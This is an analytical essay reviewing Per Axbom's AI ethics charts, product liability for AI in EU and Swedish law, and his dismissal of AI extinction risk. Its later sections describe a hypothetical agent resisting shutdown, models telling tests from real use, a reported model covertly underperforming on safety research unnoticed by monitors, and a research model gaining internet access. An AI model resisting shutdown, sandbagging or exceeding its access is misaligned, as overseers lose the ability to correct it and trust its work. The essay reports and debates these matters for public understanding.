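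Axbom wrongly attributed the shoe exercise to Alexa as well, so in his version the assistant seems to lead the girl from a harmless game to a deadly one. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge' to child* (2021) mentions that Alexa had reportedly taken its answer from an article warning people about such challenges. Axbom missed this detail, which would have helped him. He explained that chatbots will repeat dangerous information if they have access to it. Here the source seems to have been sensible, and Alexa passed on the instructions without the warning.

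He then compared Amazon's response with other manufacturers'. IKEA recalls soft toys if a child could choke on the eyes, and carmakers recall cars over a couple of loose screws, often before anyone is harmed, but Amazon only had to announce a fix. He had already used the case in the 2022 talk, where he called it naive to think that one update would prevent all future harm.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Amazon, unlike a toymaker, can change its product in every home without the owners doing anything, which may protect children faster than a recall. But parents can't check an update the way they can check that they have returned a toy, and Amazon's statement to the BBC didn't explain whether it had blocked one challenge or dangerous advice in general.

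### Liability for software

Axbom asked who should be responsible when a chatbot contributes to harm, and European lawmakers have since partly answered that question. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. This strict liability extends to software (Council of the EU, 2024). Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) by the international law firm CMS.

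Sweden is running slightly late. Its existing act, from 1992, generally excludes software because it isn't a physical object, according to CMS's *Product Liability and Warranty Litigation in Sweden*. The government's draft of a new act, in Regeringen's *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026), set a start date of December 9. But a notice from the Swedish parliament, Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), gives January 1, 2027, 23 days after the deadline. The responsible committee had backed the bill by November 19, and parliament scheduled the vote for November 25. The Netherlands has already passed its law, which takes effect on December 9 and covers developers and sellers of AI products, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *More parties liable for defective products*.

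The Swedish draft deals with several of Axbom's complaints from 2023:

- **No stated purpose.** A court would consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and how the company marketed it. "Bard is not search" would be a poor defence for a company that knew people would search with it.
- **Disclaimers.** Contract terms that leave an injured person worse off than the act does would have no effect, so a "beta" label in the small print wouldn't remove liability.
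- **Updates.** As long as the maker can still update the software, a court would judge its safety as of the time of the injury, not the time of sale.
- **Answers that nobody can reproduce.** Axbom had worried that victims couldn't prove harm because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time. If full proof is impossible or especially difficult, they would only have to show that a defect is probable, and the maker could then try to disprove it.

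The draft also has gaps. A maker is not liable if it shows that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that may appeal to AI companies. The 1992 rules would still apply to products already on the market when the act takes effect. Compensation requires actual damage, so a family in the Livdahls' position would get nothing. Axbom wanted the authorities to step in before anyone got hurt. Under the draft, a recall is one sign that a product may be unsafe, but a compensation law can only indirectly encourage the authorities to act early.

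EU law goes less far on humanlike design. A chatbot can meet the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and still be designed to beg forgiveness. That duty largely kept its start date of August 2, 2026, according to *Updates to the AI Act and Product Liability Directive* by the Nordic law firm Hannes Snellman.

### Motives and timing

Axbom gives personal reasons for accepting the 2022 invitation. In *Raoul Wallenberg Talks #1*, he recalls using an Atari home computer to write a school paper about Raoul Wallenberg, the Swedish diplomat who saved tens of thousands of Jews and others in wartime Hungary. He learned from it that obeying the law and living ethically can be different things. This and the meeting with Peter explain why the talk mattered to him, but both came decades earlier, so they don't explain why he took up AI when he did.

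The order of his work suggests that he came to AI gradually. He had been asking how digital services affect people since 2016, had researched a chatbot for the health services, and had included invisible automated decisions in his 2021 chart. The institute's invitation then gave him a reason to bring this material together. ChatGPT came later and seems to have shifted his criticism from skewed data to how companies design and sell their products, while changing his broader subject less.

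Axbom also kept the earlier argument. *AI and Humans* (Axbom, 2023) reused slides from the human rights talk that November. A month earlier he had drawn a larger map of who is responsible for AI and whom it affects, adding investors, researchers, activists, the workers who label training data, and a group he called "de bortglömda", the forgotten (Axbom, 2023).

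## The AI harms charts and the dispute over extinction risk

On May 30, 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three days later, Axbom released a chart called *The Elements of AI Ethics*. In his launch note, he complained of a "misleading narrative of doom" and said he wanted to draw attention to tangible harms that people can do something about.

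### Eighteen elements

Axbom kept the six sections of his 2021 chart but cut the number of elements from 32 to 18. Four kept their old names, shown here in italics.

| Section | Elements |
|---|---|
| Organisation (5) | Accountability projection, *Monoculture*, Deception by design, *Power concentration*, Fearmongering sentience claims |
| Machine (2) | Acceleration of bias and prejudice, *Invisible decision-making* |
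| Society (2) | Values detachment, Acceleration of misinformation |
| Human (5) | Acceleration of fraud and deepfakes, Acceleration of injustice, Content moderator trauma, Data / privacy breaches, Instigation of self-harm and violence |
| Supervision (2) | Obscured data theft, Regulatory avoidance |
| Environment (2) | *Supply chain neglect*, Carbon costs |

Axbom adapted several of the others from older elements. He turned Algorithmic injustice into Acceleration of injustice and Privacy devaluation into Data / privacy breaches, and narrowed Ecological neglect to Carbon costs. Four names begin with "acceleration" because he sees AI largely as speeding up harms people were already doing. Obscured data theft, the use of people's writing and pictures as training material without their consent, has no close match in the 2021 chart. The AI chart omits Attention economy and Surveillance capitalism,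 although he considers everything in the older chart still relevant.

Axbom's *The Elements of AI Ethics*, the web page that explains the chart, cites news stories for many of the elements, mostly from 2023. One is about a lawyer who filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Another is *Time*'s investigation of workers who earned about $2 an hour making ChatGPT safer. Such stories show that a harm has happened, but not how often.

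Some of the evidence is thinner. Under fraud, Axbom links to a CNN story about Jennifer DeStefano, who got a call from what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter, sobbing and saying she had been kidnapped. The daughter was safe. DeStefano believed that scammers had cloned the girl's voice, but Axbom's example contains no other evidence that AI was involved. He gives no example of Values detachment, the idea that people who hand decisions to a machine give up the reasoning and doubt that went into them, which may have mattered more than the decisions. That could well be true, but it is closer to a prediction than a report of harm that has already happened.

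Three elements look different now:

- **Self-harm.** In 2023 Axbom cited a widow who blamed a chatbot for her husband's suicide, and asked whether manufacturers could guarantee that nothing similar would happen again. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide.
- **Copyright.** Axbom wrote that generative tools seemed to be "getting away with ignoring copyright". Anthropic has since settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That settlement was about pirated copies, and American courts haven't settled whether companies may train on other people's work without asking.
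- **Energy.** In December 2023 Axbom added a finding that making 1,000 images with a powerful model emits about as much carbon dioxide as driving 4.1 miles. That is under seven metres of driving per image, which makes a poor case against any one user. The totals are more worrying. Durand (2026), in *Who Gets the Grid?*, reports that data centres waiting to connect to Ontario's grid could ask for more than 10,000 megawatts, in a province whose recent peak demand was about 25,000. These are requests, and not all of them are for AI.

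### Accountability projection and the hammer

Axbom coined the term "accountability projection" for when a company makes or uses an AI system that does harm, then blames the system. He borrowed "projection" from psychology, where it means attributing your own weakness to something or someone else. His example is a manufacturer whose washing machine shrinks all your clothes, and who escapes any responsibility by claiming the machine has a "mind of its own". In slides from November 2023, Axbom worded the excuse as "it's 'hallucinating'" and added that the company accepts no responsibility "unless everything goes well".

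He considers this very similar to "moral outsourcing", a term coined by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury for the way AI makers leave moral decisions to machines, as if the makers had no say in the output. The two differ slightly in timing. A bank outsources the decision when it lets a model decide who gets a loan, and is projecting if it then tells a rejected customer that the algorithm is at fault.

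The washing machine comparison shows how silly the excuse is, but it obscures a difference between the two cases. A repairer can open the machine and find the broken thermostat, while the developers of a language model often can't say why it gave a particular answer. A company may be telling the truth when it says its model did something it didn't intend and can't explain, but that doesn't absolve the company of responsibility. Axbom tends to treat the factual claim itself as an excuse, which causes problems when he discusses extinction risk.

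By June 2023 Axbom had also drawn a poster, *If a Hammer Was Like AI*, for people who say AI is "just a tool", no different from a hammer (Axbom, 2023). It labels a drawing of a hammer with the traits it would need to resemble AI. The hammer would copy most buildings in the industrialised world without consent and aim for the most average one. It might reveal other customers' blueprints. Nobody could own it, only subscribe to it forever. When it broke and hurt someone, the manufacturer would say it had a mind of its own.

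Axbom doesn't mind people calling AI a tool, but in the notes to his poster *If a hammer was like AI*, he objects to calling it "just" a tool. The word suggests that all tools are ethically alike and that only the user's intentions matter. His best example is a touchless soap dispenser that doesn't react to dark skin. The user's skill and goodwill can't make it work, because the fault is in how it was built.

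Axbom is less careful with the poster's numbers. It gives the hammer's energy use as about 100 times that of other tools, a figure he admits is "intentionally provocative". One calculation behind it takes an estimate that a ChatGPT query uses ten times the energy of a Google search, then multiplies by ten for the prompts needed to get the answer you want. But people often need several searches too. The notes also give AI engineers' share of humanity as 0.0004%. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's summary of his 2022 talk contains the same error, so it may have been Axbom's own.

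Another companion piece expands on one element of the chart, bias. For his teaching, Axbom redrew a diagram by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag, with their approval. Their 2021 paper identifies where bias can enter a machine learning system, from data collection to use. It can exist before development starts, as it did in the old CVs used to train Amazon's recruitment tool. It can enter when a group is missing from the data, or when developers measure a convenient stand-in for what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Later, it can enter through test data that doesn't represent real users, or when a customer uses the system for something it wasn't made for. This breakdown is more useful to a project team than the chart's general warning about bias, because each problem needs a different fix. For example, collecting more data won't help if the developers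 are measuring the wrong thing.

In 2026 Axbom reissued the 18 elements as cards on his card site and added a new deck, *Harms of the AI ecosystem*, based on one of his infographics. The new deck also has 18 cards, but in four categories instead of six. According to Axbom, the categories deal with the inputs AI needs, control over it, its use on people and what remains afterwards. The new deck starts with the inputs, whereas the 2023 chart sorts harms by where they arise or whom they affect and covers mines and power stations in the last of its six sections.

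### Two larger catalogues

Axbom states no rule for what gets into his chart. Two projects from 2024 went about it more systematically.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database compiled from published classifications of AI risk. For the first version, its researchers found 43 classifications in a literature search and extracted 777 risks, which they sorted by cause and subject. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) also draws on earlier taxonomies, but combines them with a large collection of documented incidents. The team revised its categories with experts and had other people try applying them to cases. It included members from universities, Volkswagen's machine learning laboratory and India's telecommunications department.

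Both methods protect against one person's blind spots, which Axbom's can't, but each has blind spots of its own. A worry can appear many times in the MIT database because authors copy from one another, even if it has never come true. A collection of incidents misses harm that never becomes an incident. For example, nobody files a report when a language is absent from the training data, a harm Axbom's chart covers under Monoculture. Still, he says his chart shows harm that is already happening, and Abercrombie and colleagues have a better basis for that claim. The advantage of his chart is that a group can take in its 18 elements in a morning's workshop, which nobody could do with 777.

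The MIT researchers also recorded whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, and attributed roughly half to AI systems. Axbom would probably call this accountability projection, since he holds that "machines aren't unethical, but the makers of machines can act unethically". But the researchers' classification records what triggers a harm and leaves open who should be held accountable for it. The MIT risks include an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Axbom's chart also includes that fear, but lists it separately.

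### "It will kill us all!"

Beside the 18 elements, Axbom drew a nineteenth item, "It will kill us all!" He labelled it "Imagined Harm" and the others "Real harm that is actually happening". The caption in *The Elements of AI Ethics* (Axbom, 2023) describes the imagined harm as what "bad actors" want "regulators, media and YOU" to focus on. On the accompanying page, Axbom writes that there is no evidence for it and that spreading the idea is itself harmful.

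He says such claims pull attention away from real harms, make people trust a system's output more because it seems to come from an all-powerful being, and support the habit of blaming the machine. He says they also give power to the people issuing the warnings, who appear to be the only ones able to save everybody else and so get to tell lawmakers how to regulate.

He had made much of the same argument two months earlier, in response to an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Axbom's *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic* raises some good practical objections. He asked who would check whether a laboratory was secretly training a stronger model, and what anyone could fix in half a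 year. He also pointed out that the letter contained almost nothing about people whom existing systems were already hurting, and that its organisers had chosen a remedy without asking those people.

His arguments about motives were weaker. He connected the institute with longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a moral priority, and accused its supporters of neglecting people alive now. But extinction in the coming decades would kill everyone now living, so people can worry about it without being longtermists. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that the "technocrat billionaires" behind AI talk up their fear because they expect to escape abuse if they can claim to be the technology's master.

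The main problem with Axbom's criticism is the word "sentience". He accused the letter of insinuating it, but the phrases he quotes are about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about losing control of civilisation, neither of which requires a machine to feel anything. The usual argument is that developers train a system by rewarding results they can measure, and it may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they wanted. For example, if a company trains an agent to keep a service online, and shutting the agent down would take the service offline, a capable enough agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. If such a system could outplan the people trying to correct it, they might not get another chance to do so.

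This argument may be wrong, but showing that chatbots aren't conscious doesn't refute it. It also assumes that a system may do things its makers didn't intend. Axbom distrusts that claim because companies use it as an excuse, but he could accept the claim and still reject the excuse. A company that releases something it can't control bears more responsibility, and the signatories had compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, areas where governments restrict what manufacturers can do.

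His reply to the danger itself is that all the harms are human-made and "hence are under human control". That doesn't follow. People make plenty of things they can't easily stop, climate change among them. His own entry on Invisible decision-making warns that companies sometimes lose track of how their code works. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat the idea that people will have many chances to step in as a separate argument from the complaint about distraction, and it does need its own defence. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.)

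Axbom also didn't consistently apply his own distinction between real and imagined harm. He listed people with bad intentions using AI to invent chemical weapons among the present dangers that the pause letter had neglected. His source was a report that an AI system had suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. The system had only suggested molecules, and he had no case of anyone making a weapon from one. He was right to include the risk, because a danger, including extinction, can deserve attention before anyone has died of it.

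### Who benefits from the warning

Axbom's suspicion of the companies has some basis. Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI rules, withdrew the threat two days later, and signed the extinction statement within days of making it. One could reasonably conclude that he would rather see a distant danger regulated than OpenAI's current products.

This explanation doesn't fit the other signatories very well. An essay on the site Marxistarkiv names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as the two most prominent researchers worried about extinction. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had just left Google to speak more freely. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who dismissed the danger and was the only one of the three then working for a large AI company, Meta.

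*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim by measuring how different accounts of AI risk affect people's concerns. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. Participants stayed just as alert to present problems after dramatic warnings, and they worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe. The researchers had no obvious wish to help people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Hoes for announcing the result with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", but accepts the finding.

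This is good evidence against one part of Axbom's claim. His caption named regulators, the media and "YOU", and the experiments tested only the last. A person can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Attention to extinction could still displace other issues there, and an online experiment can't settle whether it does.

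Axbom offers no evidence that warnings that AI may wipe out humanity make people trust a chatbot's answers. Such warnings could as easily make people hesitate to ask a chatbot for medical advice.

Axbom could have taken a more modest position, as Brookings and AlgorithmWatch do, by putting present harms first without calling long-term risks imaginary. His chart would have lost only its nineteenth item. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable systems could pose extreme risks but would deal with more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also takes long-term risks seriously, and objects only when attention to superintelligence delays the governance of today's powerful models.

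### Loss of control by late 2026

"No evidence" was already a strong claim in 2023, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a more careful version of it. The paper breaks the extinction argument into a chain, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, in which the system's goals conflict fatally with human ones. In the record of 2023 to 2025, it finds no sustained self-improvement, no independent strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that developers couldn't fix. Like Axbom, it concludes that the extinction story mainly serves as a distraction. But nobody would survive to record human extinction, so the absence of the last link from the record is weak reassurance, and the earlier links are more useful to monitor.

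The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international panel of experts, found that AI systems of the time couldn't yet escape human control in a lasting way but were improving at some of the skills they would need, such as working independently for long periods. It also noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. Bengio chaired the panel, so the report isn't independent of the dispute.

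That November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitoring systems mostly missed this. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for about eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access.

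Axbom might answer that this is a company advertising how powerful its products are, but customers don't usually pay for a model that quietly does bad work. OpenAI also wasn't projecting, since it presented both problems as its own to fix. Both episodes show models acting against their developers' wishes in ways the developers failed to notice or prevent, which is the starting point of the extinction argument. That is some evidence for the argument, though nobody died and neither episode shows that extinction is likely. It would take much more than this to end humanity, and nobody knows how to measure how much more.

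Axbom hasn't revised the chart to reflect any of this. In July 2026 he still described extinction there as an imagined harm with nothing to back it up. The page's last dated update, on the carbon footprint of images, is from December 2023, so he may have just left the text alone. But he had reissued the elements as cards that year, a natural time to reconsider it.
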